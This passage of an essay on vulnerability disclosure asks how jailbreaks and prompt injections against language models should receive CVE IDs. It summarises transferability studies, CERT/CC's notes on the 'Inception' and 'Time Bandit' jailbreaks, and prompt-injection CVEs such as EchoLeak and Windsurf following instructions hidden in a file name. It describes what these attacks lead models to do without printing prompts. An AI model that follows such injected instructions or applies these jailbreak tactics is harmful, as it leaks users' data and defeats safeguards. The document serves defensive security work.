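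CNAs treated a later HTTP/2 flaw differently. In the CONTINUATION Flood attack, a client sends endless header fragments until the server runs out of memory or processing power. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, attributed it to the many implementations that failed to limit those fragments. TechRadar's *This hugely dangerous new DoS attack could crash web servers* lists nine CVE IDs for different implementations, and the protocol itself got none. *The CVE program's new rules* (2024), by the security company Semgrep, points out that neither attack affected every use of HTTP/2 and that suppliers couldn't repair either with a single fix. It concludes that "independently fixable" is too vague to be useful. A protocol change might in theory solve a problem for every product even when each supplier has to write its own fix.

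A flaw called httpoxy is a better precedent for jailbreaks. Under an old convention for running programs on web servers, the server puts each header of an incoming request into a variable whose name begins with HTTP_. A header named "Proxy" becomes HTTP_PROXY, which many programs also read to find the proxy for their own outgoing requests. An attacker could redirect those requests by sending a "Proxy" header.

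When researchers publicised httpoxy in 2016, Seifried (2016), of Red Hat, listed 11 CVE IDs for it, covering PHP, Go, Tomcat and other products, and expected more. Software qualified for an ID if it turned a request's Proxy header into the HTTP_PROXY variable, and an application qualified if it used that variable unsafely. A web server that only passed the header along did not qualify. A library that trusted the variable did not qualify either, although an application using that library could.

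Even so, Apache's web server was on the list. CIRCL's *CVE-2016-5387 (GCVE-0-2016-5387)* (2016) quotes Apache as saying the ID referred to its mitigation, and adds that it was therefore "not a CVE ID for a vulnerability". Apache had followed the published standard, but it was well placed to protect the programs behind it. Current rule 4.2.7 recommends against assigning IDs to fixes.

Suppliers could almost certainly fix httpoxy independently. According to SecurityWeek, the developers of a Perl library found and fixed the problem in 2001, and the maintainers of Curl followed later that year. Other products remained vulnerable for another 15 years. A transferable jailbreak is similar because one idea works against many products, and each maker can respond alone. The main difference is that the cause of a transferable jailbreak is harder to find than the clash of names behind httpoxy, which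 anyone could point to.

### What separately trained models have in common

Models from different companies may share some training data, because companies draw on many of the same public web pages, and may be trained with similar methods. They don't normally share weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, but they may have learned to represent text internally in similar ways. Some of the best evidence on why jailbreaks transfer concerns these representations.

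Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and collected ten responses to each prompt. Another model scored every response from 0 to 1 for how fully it complied with the harmful request. A prompt's "strength" on a model was the average score of its ten responses. The researchers measured how well strength on one model predicted success on another, counting a prompt as successful if at least one of the ten responses scored 0.5 or higher.

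They measured similarity between models with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, and then compared the results for two models:

similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in either model

The score is 1 if the models group the prompts identically and 0 if they have no neighbours in common. Across 380 pairings, when two models were among the most similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other. This was also true of some dissimilar models, so similar representations do not fully explain transfer.

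Shared training data could have caused both the similarity and the transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to make models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers only to harmless prompts. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tested, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more effective against the model it imitated. This supports the view that similar representations help jailbreaks transfer, though the training could also have changed other things.

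An early case may have worked in the same way. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier results in which prompts made for two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only somewhat over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude-1. Vicuna shared no weights with GPT-3.5 but had learned from its output, since Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which at first ran on GPT-3.5.

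More recent results vary widely. *SoK* (2026), a survey that compared many attacks, found that the most transferable had an average transfer success rate of about 43%. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks developed on a Qwen model worked 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and substantially more often on several open models, including some outside the Qwen family. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), attacks hidden in images and developed on a much smaller model had only limited success against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

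Other studies found much higher rates. In *ICON* (2026), prompts that had jailbroken Claude 4.5 worked on GPT-4o 95.9% of the time and on Llama 4 92.3% of the time. Prompts that had jailbroken GPT-4o worked on Qwen-Max 67.9% of the time, a lower rate that the researchers attributed to filtering specific to Qwen-Max. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports rates of about 90% in both directions between Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek R1, which come from two Chinese companies, on one set of questions. Transfer to and from OpenAI's o4-mini was limited.

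Jailbreaks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks developed on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but the largest open model resisted many attacks developed on weaker models. Attacks from an open model still transferred at high rates to closed models from other companies, so size alone doesn't determine whether an attack transfers.

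These percentages aren't directly comparable. ICON transferred only prompts that had already succeeded on the original model, which makes its rate higher than if it had counted every attempt. Angell and colleagues warn that lenient scoring can exaggerate transfer by counting responses as successes when they don't refuse but contain nothing harmful. Still, the differences between targets within a single study suggest that suppliers' choices affect the result.

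HSSEDI favours one ID when products are vulnerable because they conform to a flawed design or protocol, and an ID for each affected codebase when "many products accidentally make the same mistake". Separately trained models fit the second case better, because no common standard requires them to represent text as they do. Angell and colleagues describe the problem as a fundamental flaw in models' representations, and if every possible language model had that flaw, it would look more like a design problem. But one model may resist most of the attacks that succeed against another, so it would be premature to treat them all as following the same flawed design.

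### Whether weights are code

In React, developers could point to the faulty lines that count as "vulnerable code" under rule 4.2.13. Nobody can do this for a particular jailbreak, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights. The program that runs the model is usually short and general, and can run many different models.

HSSEDI's definitions support both answers. It defines an executable file as one that makes a computer perform tasks "according to encoded instructions", and a data file as one that has meaning only when a program parses it. Weights are data under these definitions, but a set of weights that many companies download and build on also easily fits HSSEDI's definition of a codebase, "a software component that is shared among products". The current rules capitalise terms defined in the program's glossary but leave "vulnerable code" in lower case, so CNAs have to use their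 judgment.

Treating weights as code makes more sense than treating them as data. Suppose two companies offer the same downloaded model under different names, running on different software. If weights were only data, the companies might share no vulnerable code, and a CNA would be advised to assign two IDs to the same flaw in the same file. The separate IDs would not help people who track fixes.

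Fine-tuned copies are a harder case, because fine-tuning changes the weights. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of eight small open-weight models for five different tasks and tested whether jailbreaks of the original worked on the copies. They counted a prompt as a success only if it worked on both the original and the copy. Their best attack succeeded on average between 62.6% and 89.0% of the time, depending on the original model. Jailbreaks generally transferred better from a copy's own original than from an unrelated model, though many success rates from unrelated models still exceeded 60%.

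Tan and colleagues also compared fine-tuning methods. One common method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, so the copy contains the original model. Jailbreaks transferred to these copies 66% to 85% of the time. For the same task, they transferred 62% to 83% of the time when fine-tuning changed the original weights, and 54% to 76% after further training on human preferences. Copies therefore seem to inherit much of the original's weakness even when the weights have changed.

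HSSEDI asked how much a product must change before it counts as a different codebase, but didn't offer a threshold. For models, it would be reasonable to presume that a fine-tuned copy shares the original's vulnerable code if the same jailbreak works on both. A second ID isn't justified just because the copy's maker may be able to fix the flaw separately. Suppliers can often patch their own copies of a shared library, and rule 4.2.13 still allows only one ID for the library's flaw. A company that had heavily retrained its copy could argue for a separate ID, since doubt about whether code is shared favours separate IDs.

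A company that trains a new model on another model's answers copies no weights. The two models should therefore get separate IDs, even if the training caused the shared weakness, because the rule depends on whether products share code.

### Six products and one jailbreak

Suppose a jailbreak works on six products. Alder and Birch are closed models from different companies, which run them only on their own servers. Cedar is an open-weight model from a third company, and Cedar Legal is a law firm's publicly available fine-tuned copy of it. A travel app sends its users' questions to Alder, and a tutoring app sends its users' questions to Birch. The numbers in the table show which products would share an ID.

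| Product | If apps share their model's ID | If apps get their own IDs |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 1 |
| Travel app using Alder | 1 | 4 |
| Birch | 2 | 2 |
| Tutoring app using Birch | 2 | 5 |
| Cedar | 3 | 3 |
| Cedar Legal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **3** | **5** |

The count of three comes from treating the models as the vulnerable code. The travel app passes the user's text to Alder and displays the answer, so its users are exposed for the same reason as Alder's own users. React and Next.js share one ID for a similar reason. Rule 4.2.16.6 also fits this reading, because a supplier that discovers a flaw in something its product depends on must give the upstream supplier, if it is a CNA, the first chance to assign an ID.

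But the travel app calls Alder as a service that another company runs, whereas Next.js contains React. That sounds more like using "the functionality" of another product under rule 4.2.14. The number of IDs then depends on whether the app could have used Alder securely. If its developer could have added a filter that stopped the jailbreak, the CNA must give the app its own ID. If the tutoring app also gets its own ID for this reason, the total is five.

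Two other sources support counting the apps separately. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for a family of open-source software, considers a flaw independently fixable if a change in the affected product can address it. A new filter in the travel app would be such a change. Seifried's approach to httpoxy also allowed separate IDs for the software that created the dangerous variable and the application that misused it.

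It is hard to say what counts as using a model securely. A filter might block this text but miss a paraphrase. The travel app could limit users to a list of prepared questions, which would be secure but would remove most of the reason for using a language model. Under the last part of rule 4.2.14, a CNA that can't decide should assign separate IDs, so a literal reading leans towards five IDs.

I find three more convincing when an app relies entirely on its model's safeguards. A user who jailbreaks the travel app has bypassed only Alder's restrictions, so there is only one failed safeguard to fix. If the tutoring app had its own filter for children and the jailbreak beat that too, the filter's failure would be a second flaw, which the app's developer could fix without Birch's supplier, and the total would be four. Counting this way requires some knowledge of how each app works, which an outside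 researcher may not have.

A CNA could also decide that Cedar Legal no longer shares Cedar's code, which would add one ID to each column, for totals of four and six.

To justify a single ID, a CNA would have to find something that all six products use and that none could use securely. The best candidate is probably the general method of training a model on text and then training it to refuse some requests. But Rule 4.2.14 refers to the functionality or specification of another product, and a family of training methods is not a product. Suppliers combine those methods differently and add their own filters. The range of transfer rates also makes it difficult to claim that there is no secure way to use these methods, at least for a particular jailbreak.

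Supporters of a single ID can cite Rapid Reset, which affected many products with separate fixes and left some products unharmed. But the servers vulnerable to Rapid Reset all implemented the same published protocol, and an engineer could check whether a given server did. Alder, Birch and Cedar have no comparable shared protocol to check for. The case for one ID was disputable even for Rapid Reset.

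A single ID would also be awkward to assign. CNAs must not assign IDs outside their scope, and Alder's supplier would normally have no authority over Birch or Cedar. The suppliers could cooperate, or a CNA with a broader scope could take the case, as MITRE did with Rapid Reset. If CNAs with overlapping scopes couldn't agree on who should assign the ID, the lowest body they share in the program's hierarchy would decide.

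### Tracking fixes under each count

A security team at a company that uses all six products would want to know which ones are still vulnerable to the jailbreak. With a single ID, the team could see that all its suppliers were describing the same attack. One record can list several products with different affected and fixed versions, so products that share an ID can still have different statuses. But the CNA would need to keep the list up to date for companies it doesn't control, and that can go wrong. The original Rapid Reset record gave "n/a" as the affected product, so an automated tool couldn't match it to the software on a company's servers.

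A single ID can also make a partly fixed problem look finished. If the team closed its ticket after Alder's supplier blocked the text, it might overlook Birch and Cedar Legal. A record that also covers Cedar can't carry the program's tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services, because customers can download Cedar. Without that tag, Alder's users would lose a quick way to see that they had nothing to install.

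Three IDs would mean one for each company that trains an underlying model. Alder's record could show when Alder's supplier made its change, which would probably also protect the travel app, but people who use only the app might never find that record. Cedar's record would need to list Cedar and Cedar Legal separately, because a new version of Cedar doesn't fix Cedar Legal until the law firm retrains or replaces its copy.

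Five IDs solve that problem by naming the apps. They also give the travel app's developer a place to record its own fix, which matters if Alder's supplier does nothing. But the number of IDs grows with every app that someone tests. If Alder and Birch each had 1,000 vulnerable apps, the first column of the table would still give three IDs, while the second would give 2,003. One change to Alder might then make 1,001 records out of date. In practice there would be fewer IDs, because the rule covers only *known* vulnerable implementations and CNAs shouldn't assign IDs for products that were never publicly available. But the list would then reflect which apps researchers happened to test.

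Separate records also need links between them. The rules recommend that CNAs explain relationships between IDs when this would help, and a shared name such as httpoxy makes the records easier to find. Land (2016) put six of the httpoxy IDs under one CERT/CC note. HSSEDI warned that without such links, people waste effort on vulnerabilities they have already dealt with. That risk is worse for a jailbreak if suppliers withhold its text, because readers can't compare the attacks.

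The CVE program has been working on a way for suppliers to add information about their own products to someone else's record. The CVE Board discussed a pilot for products that depend on open-source software. It would likely involve suppliers that already publish VEX files, which are machine-readable statements of whether a known flaw affects a particular product. The pilot was also a main topic in the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025). If the program extended it to closed models, the travel app's developer could report under Alder's ID whether the app is affected. App users would then get most of the benefit of five IDs with only three.

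A CNA can correct the number of IDs later, but splitting one ID causes less confusion than merging several. To split an ID, the CNA assigns new ones and can keep the old one for part of the problem. To merge several, it must reject the redundant published IDs, and people may go on using them, as they did with the rejected ID for Next.js. A CNA therefore has some reason to start with three IDs and add others only for apps whose own safeguards have failed.

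## How jailbreaks and prompt injections have been recorded so far

Two jailbreaks that worked on most of the leading chatbots in 2025 share a number from the coordination centre CERT/CC but have no CVE ID. Prompt injections do get CVE IDs, usually a separate one for each product. In March 2026, a jailbreak of a single company's chatbot also received a CVE ID.

### CERT/CC's two jailbreak notes

CERT/CC publishes numbered notes about flaws that researchers report to it. Each note's number begins with VU and covers a whole case, which may include several CVE IDs, as the httpoxy note did. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 25 April 2025) covers jailbreaks from two reporters. The first, called "Inception", worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second worked on all of these except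 Meta AI. Each jailbreak used almost exactly the same wording on every service it affected, which CERT/CC took as a sign of "a systemic weakness within many popular AI systems".

One number therefore covers 15 combinations of jailbreak and service. Assigning one CVE ID per jailbreak for each separately trained model, as the CVE rules mostly suggest, could have produced as many as 15 IDs. CERT/CC assigned none, and in its data file for the note, the list of CVE IDs and every CVSS field are empty. CERT/CC does use CVE IDs in other notes. For example, Vulners, which copies CERT/CC's notes, shows one for a flaw in SGLang, a program for running language models. Instead of scoring the jailbreaks, CERT/CC wrote that they were "of low severity on their own" but that their reach made an attack more likely.

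CERT/CC published little about how the suppliers responded. It contacted seven companies, five on 6 March and the last, X, only 17 days before publication. Microsoft isn't among the seven, although Copilot is on the list of affected services. CERT/CC wrote that various suppliers had sent statements and changed their services, but it printed a statement only from DeepSeek. It listed the other six companies' status as "Unknown", so customers can't tell which services are now safe.

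DeepSeek's status for Inception is "Not Affected", although CERT/CC's description names DeepSeek as affected by both jailbreaks. DeepSeek didn't deny that the jailbreak worked, but called it a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". It also said that the "system prompt" the model had revealed was a hallucination, so no real information had leaked. The status therefore reflects a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability, not a test result.

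This matters more in the version of the notes that CERT/CC publishes in CSAF, a standard format that security software can read. The CSAF file has separate entries for the two jailbreaks, both numbered VU#667211. The only supplier in its product list is DeepSeek, listed as not affected, so a company that relied on the file would find no affected product. CERT/CC does warn that its notes mainly identify suppliers, not specific products.

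Three months earlier, CERT/CC had published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a note numbered VU#733789 on a jailbreak of one product. Dave Kuszmar reported this jailbreak, "Time Bandit", before he reported Inception. It worked through ordinary chat without logging in, and also through ChatGPT's web search, which required an account. CERT/CC told OpenAI about it on 16 December 2024 and published the note on 30 January 2025. OpenAI had mitigated the problem by then, and CERT/CC quoted a company spokesperson in the note, but the supplier section lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and includes no statement from the company.

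CERT/CC reproduced Time Bandit several times. ChatGPT removed the prompt, stating that it violated usage policies, and then answered it anyway. The main objection to CVE IDs for jailbreaks is that safeguards are inherently imperfect at recognising forbidden requests. Here ChatGPT did recognise the request, and the failure came afterwards. That sounds more like an ordinary software defect and makes Time Bandit a better candidate for a CVE ID than most jailbreaks, but it still doesn't have one. The 27 July 2026 version of the CERT/CC file for the note has an entry for each of the two routes, but no CVE ID or score. Its product list is empty, although the title names ChatGPT-4o.

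CERT/CC doesn't seem to publish such notes regularly. No jailbreak appears in Vulners' copy of the notes from mid-December 2025 to June 2026, or in CERT/CC's own list for 7 August to 16 September. The AI-related notes from those periods concern the software around models. One describes a flaw in MS-Agent, a framework for building AI agents, that could let an attacker run commands on the underlying computer through a chat prompt or other outside text.

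### Neural networks in general and one email filter

CERT/CC had already tried giving one number to a flaw in a whole technology. In March 2020, CERT/CC published a note on adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The note covers neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors. Suppose a trained network *f* gives an input *x* the label *y*. The network is vulnerable if an attacker can find another input *x′* such that:

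|*x′* − *x*| < ε, *f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*x′*) = *y′*

Here ε is a small distance and *y′* is a wrong label chosen by the attacker. In CERT/CC's examples, researchers fooled facial recognition with specially made glasses and used stickers on the road to make a Tesla change lanes.

CERT/CC called this "a vulnerability in the algorithm". It didn't contact or list any suppliers, because the note didn't describe a flaw in a specific product, and it noted that suppliers rarely disclose which algorithms they use. The CVSS table shows a base score of 0 only because nobody filled in the metrics, so the score doesn't mean the flaw is harmless. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training models on adversarial examples and adding other defences around them, but warned that such training doesn't guarantee protection.

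Defenders could learn from the note to distrust almost any neural network that strangers could feed inputs to, but not which of their products were vulnerable or which version to install. A single ID covering every model that jailbreaks can affect would have the same drawback. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) proposes treating such failures as candidates for the CWE catalogue. The catalogue already had one suitable entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that don't adequately detect or handle adversarial inputs.

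Eleven days after CERT/CC's note, a CVE record appeared for an attack on one product's machine-learning filter. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, Proofpoint Email Protection put its scores in email headers. An attacker could collect those scores, build a copy of the filter and study the copy to learn how to write malicious emails that scored well. Attackers use a similar method when they develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model and then try it on a closed one.

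MITRE assigned the ID, and the CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634* links to Proofpoint's own advisories. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) gives a low CVSS 3 score of 3.7 and lists versions up to 8 September 2019 as vulnerable. CNAs normally leave out spam filter bypasses, but this filter also revealed its scores to outsiders, and Proofpoint could stop that without building a perfect filter. That probably makes the ID defensible even under the current rules. Most jailbreaks don't come with a separate defect that the supplier can remove.

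### Prompt injections with CVE IDs

The table shows six CVE records that involve instructions to a language model. In the last two, the attacker is the system's own user.

| CVE ID | Product | Assigned by | What the attack achieves | CVSS score (version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab | GitLab | Reveals a private issue | 6.4 (3.1) |
| CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | Discloses information | 9.3 (3.1) |
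| CVE-2025-36730 | Windsurf | Tenable | Makes the tool follow instructions in a file name | 4.6 (4.0) |
| CVE-2025-64320 | Salesforce Agentforce Vibes Extension | Salesforce | Injects code | 6.5 (3.1), added by CISA |
| CVE-2026-4399 | 1millionbot Millie chat | INCIBE | Gets prohibited answers and misuses the service | 8.7 (4.0) |
| CVE-2026-126767 | OpsTree REMS | VulnCheck | Reveals the system prompt | 5.3 (4.0) |

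GitLab is a platform where teams store code and discuss problems in "issues", some of them private. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces GitLab's record for CVE-2024-3303, a vulnerability that let an attacker with an ordinary account use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The attack was difficult and needed some action by a victim. GitLab listed three ranges of vulnerable versions and a fixed version for each. It could do this because the attacker was reading data without permission, a conventional breach of confidentiality, and because GitLab could fix its own application. Customers didn't need to know which language model GitLab used.

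The best-known case is CVE-2025-32711, also called EchoLeak. According to SecurityWeek, Aim Security found that attackers could get Microsoft 365 Copilot to send out sensitive information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) has the CVE program's tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services, and its version field contains only a dash. Customers can learn that the flaw existed and how serious it was, but they have no version number to check.

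Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw 9.3, assuming that the harm reached beyond Copilot and that the attacker could also alter some data. NVD assumed neither and scored it 7.5.

Microsoft has continued this practice. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*, on a later Copilot flaw, states that users need to take no action and that the ID's purpose is "to provide further transparency".

Prompt injections can also transfer between products. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in six months of testing AI coding tools, including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline. The attacks combined prompt injection with the tools' legitimate features to steal data or run code. Marzouk called some of the attack chains "universal" because they affected every tool he tested, which would make them transferable in the sense used for jailbreaks. He grouped the flaws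 under the name IDEsaster, and 24 of them have CVE IDs.

CERT/CC put 15 combinations of jailbreak and chatbot under one identifier, while the coding tools have at least two dozen between them. The coding-tool flaws qualified because their effects were different, involving stolen data and unauthorised code, which any CNA would recognise as harms. Each maker could also change how its own tool used the features involved, which fits the CVE program's preference for separate IDs when products don't share code.

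Salesforce divided its flaws even more finely. On 4 November 2025 it published three IDs for flaws of the same type. Two are for Mulesoft Anypoint Code Builder, where one flaw allowed code injection (fixed in version 1.11.6) and the other allowed changes to configuration files (fixed in 1.12.1). The third is for code injection in the Agentforce Vibes Extension. The two code-injection records have almost the same wording, apart from the product and version.

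In the Windsurf case, an attacker could write instructions into a file name, and Windsurf would add them to the user's prompt and follow them. The security company Tenable recorded the model as well as the product, specifying Windsurf version 1.10.7 in "Write" mode with the SWE-1 model. Records of jailbreaks would need similar detail, because the same application may respond differently with another model. But someone who runs Windsurf with a different model can't tell from Tenable's record whether they are safe.

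### A chatbot jailbreak with a CVE ID

Spain's INCIBE assigned CVE-2026-4399 to a flaw in Millie, a chatbot from the company 1millionbot. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026) calls the flaw a prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak by the definition used here, because the attacker is a user who gets around the chatbot's restrictions to obtain "prohibited information and information outside its intended context". INCIBE also wrote that the attack evades containment measures from the model's training.

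INCIBE also said that a user could run unrelated tasks with 1millionbot's resources or its OpenAI API key, the credential that lets it use OpenAI's models. Misuse of a company's account is easier to call a security problem than a forbidden answer is. INCIBE didn't say whether it would have assigned a CVE ID for the answers alone, so the case only partly supports giving CVE IDs to jailbreaks like the drug recipe.

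The score doesn't reflect either harm very well. INCIBE rated the loss of confidentiality as high and recorded no effect on integrity or availability, but a forbidden answer needn't contain anyone's secrets, and using someone else's account doesn't in itself reveal any. VulnCheck, by contrast, rated the confidentiality loss in the OpsTree REMS record as low, according to CIRCL, although that attack revealed hidden instructions. INCIBE's notice also covers a second flaw in Millie that let anyone with a conversation's ID read another user's private chat. That flaw scored 7.0, lower than the jailbreak, partly because the attacker needed the ID.

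The ID names only Millie, even though some of the restrictions that failed may have been in an OpenAI model. This matches the approach of giving an application its own ID when its own safeguards fail. Other companies that use the same model can't learn from the ID whether the technique would work on their chatbots.

Even the version information is unreliable. According to INCIBE's notice, 1millionbot fixed the flaw in version 3.6.0, and earlier versions are vulnerable. But the version fields in the CVE Program's *Multiple vulnerabilities in 1millionbot Millie chatbot* (2026) mark 3.6.0 as vulnerable and all other versions as unaffected by default. A tool that relied on those fields would flag the fixed version and miss the vulnerable ones. A person reading the whole record would probably notice the error, because the record also mentions the fix.

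### Counting AI-related CVE records

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) examined about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. It used a system of several AI agents, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticises it, to sort each record into one of three categories: unrelated to AI, a traditional flaw in the AI supply chain, or a flaw with adversarial AI implications. The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's list of attack types.

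About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Traditional supply chain flaws made up about 1.05% of all records, and only 0.52%, or about 670, involved adversarial AI. Most of the effort to disclose the adversarial AI cases dates from 2024 onwards.

These figures are weak evidence of how often CNAs accept jailbreaks, because the adversarial total combines many kinds of attack and the count of published records leaves out reports that CNAs rejected or researchers never submitted. Maugeri also found that some of NIST's attack types were poorly represented. CVE descriptions are often short, and Maugeri recommends that future studies also use full advisories, related catalogue entries and more advanced language models.

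The total also depends heavily on what counts as AI. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, the security company Trend Micro used eight subcategories of AI and counted 2,130 AI-related CVE IDs in 2025 alone, or 4.42% of that year's total. Such flaws were more common in 2025 than in the period most of Maugeri's data covers, but a broader definition probably also explains part of the gap.

### Identifiers for types and techniques

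CWE-1427 is the catalogue's entry for prompt injection. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. An employee of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and the CWE program's AI working group contributed to it. CIRCL lists 29 CVE records that cite it, the newest from November 2026.

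CWE-1427 doesn't fit jailbreaks particularly well. In its guidance, the CWE program asks CNAs to check that the fault lies in how a product constructs its prompts, and warns that with jailbreaking the root cause "might be a different weakness". A user can jailbreak a chatbot with a direct request even when the developer has kept instructions and user input separate. INCIBE nevertheless used CWE-1427 for Millie.

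GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists "prompt injection" as an alternative term, but defines prompt injection as an attack that may exploit this weakness or others. A search for CWE-1427 alone would therefore miss some prompt injections, such as EchoLeak, which Microsoft filed under CWE-74, a much broader entry for injection flaws.

A developer can use CWE-1427 to learn what kind of mistake to look for and how to test for it. Someone who runs a product also needs the CVE ID. In October 2026 CIRCL listed a new GitLab record, CVE-2026-96893, with the same title as CVE-2024-3303. A customer who had installed the 2025 fix for the earlier flaw and went by the title could easily have thought they were already protected, but the new flaw required another upgrade.

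0DIN, a bounty programme that Mozilla founded in 2024, numbers individual jailbreaks and lists the models on which each one worked. Its *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "API System Instructions" Tactic* covers DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Grok 2 under one case number. Researchers would probably prefer this approach of one entry per discovery. The entry also gives a separate test result for each model (73 for DeepSeek V3, 64 for Grok 2 and 41 for GPT-4o). CERT/CC's note on Inception has no comparable results for each model.

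0DIN tags the entry with six techniques, among them "Deceptive Formatting" and "Goal Hijacking". Defenders can use the tags to find related attacks, but two jailbreaks with the same tag may need different countermeasures. The jailbreak's severity is "Low", but it is at level 3, "Significant Risk", on a separate scale of social impact.

The public entry leaves out most of what a defender would need to act. 0DIN gives the full prompts, their variants and the detection signatures only to paying customers. That keeps the attack away from casual misusers, but a company that doesn't subscribe can't test its own chatbot against it. The entry also doesn't show whether any of the three suppliers has responded or blocked the jailbreak. 0DIN published the entry in November 2025, eight months after its stated disclosure date, and hosted models can change a great deal in that time.

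Other databases assign their own IDs. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) lists another of 0DIN's multi-model jailbreaks as AVID-2026-R0061. It repeats 0DIN's scores for each model and adds the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Knowing the temperature would help anyone who had the prompt repeat the test. But a security team whose tools search only for CVE IDs would find neither 0DIN's entry nor AVID's.

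## Bug bounties that exclude jailbreaks

Meta learned of the React flaw through its bug bounty, and within four days it had confirmed and fixed the flaw and published a CVE record. A report can start this process only if it falls within the bounty's scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw that the company accepts reports about. When a company excludes jailbreaks, its staff can close a report of one without trying the prompt. Nobody then works out which versions the jailbreak affects or considers whether it is a vulnerability, so the company has little reason to assign a CVE ID.

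Exclusion from a bounty doesn't rule out a CVE ID. A researcher can still publish the jailbreak, which brings in a Root if the supplier refuses to assign an ID. Some companies also fix kinds of flaws that their policies don't mention. Piao and colleagues cite Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, whose disclosure policy didn't mention AI flaws even though the company had repaired one that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. A company may also pay for a report without regarding the problem as a vulnerability, as OpenAI now does.

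### OpenAI's exclusion since 2023

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless the problem also had a verifiable security impact on one of its services. The company's reason, as quoted by TechTarget, was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs" that it could fix directly. A jailbreak could therefore have qualified if it exposed another customer's data, but not if it only produced a drug recipe.

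On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) announced a second public program, the Safety Bug Bounty, which covers abuse and safety risks that may not meet the company's criteria for a security vulnerability. But it excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI gives as examples those that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. The program accepts attacks in which outside text takes over a user's AI agent, some other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around measures such as account bans.

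OpenAI can reward other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition repeats the objection from 2023. A jailbreak that OpenAI could stop only by retraining a model would probably not meet it. Time Bandit, in which ChatGPT recognised a forbidden request and then answered it anyway, might have had a more specific fix. But the user is the attacker in a jailbreak, so Time Bandit may still fail the "user harm" condition.

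OpenAI's bug bounty program accepts attacks in which outside text hijacks an agent only if they work at least 50% of the time. How strict this rule is in practice depends on how many attempts a researcher makes. The program excludes jailbreaks however reliable they are. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high because a single success can do serious damage. The objection has some force, since if a hidden instruction in an email worked on one agent in five, an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people would still hijack about 200 agents. But OpenAI's staff have to see an attack work before they can investigate it, and a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

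The rule may be less strict than it looks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* also quotes the program's terms, under which OpenAI accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke.

According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for reporting a severe, consistently reproducible problem and recommending clear steps to address it. Few seem to have earned close to that. The forum post counted six rewarded reports over three months, with an average payout of $250, the minimum. Its author thought the most likely explanation was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects, so outsiders can't tell whether researchers found few problems or OpenAI accepted few of their reports.

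### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

Google doesn't consider a bounty "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It wants users to report these issues through the feedback tools in its products, with details of the model and the context. The bounty does cover attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information.

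Google's older program for abuse risks used a different criterion. In March 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools. One example was getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer was already online.

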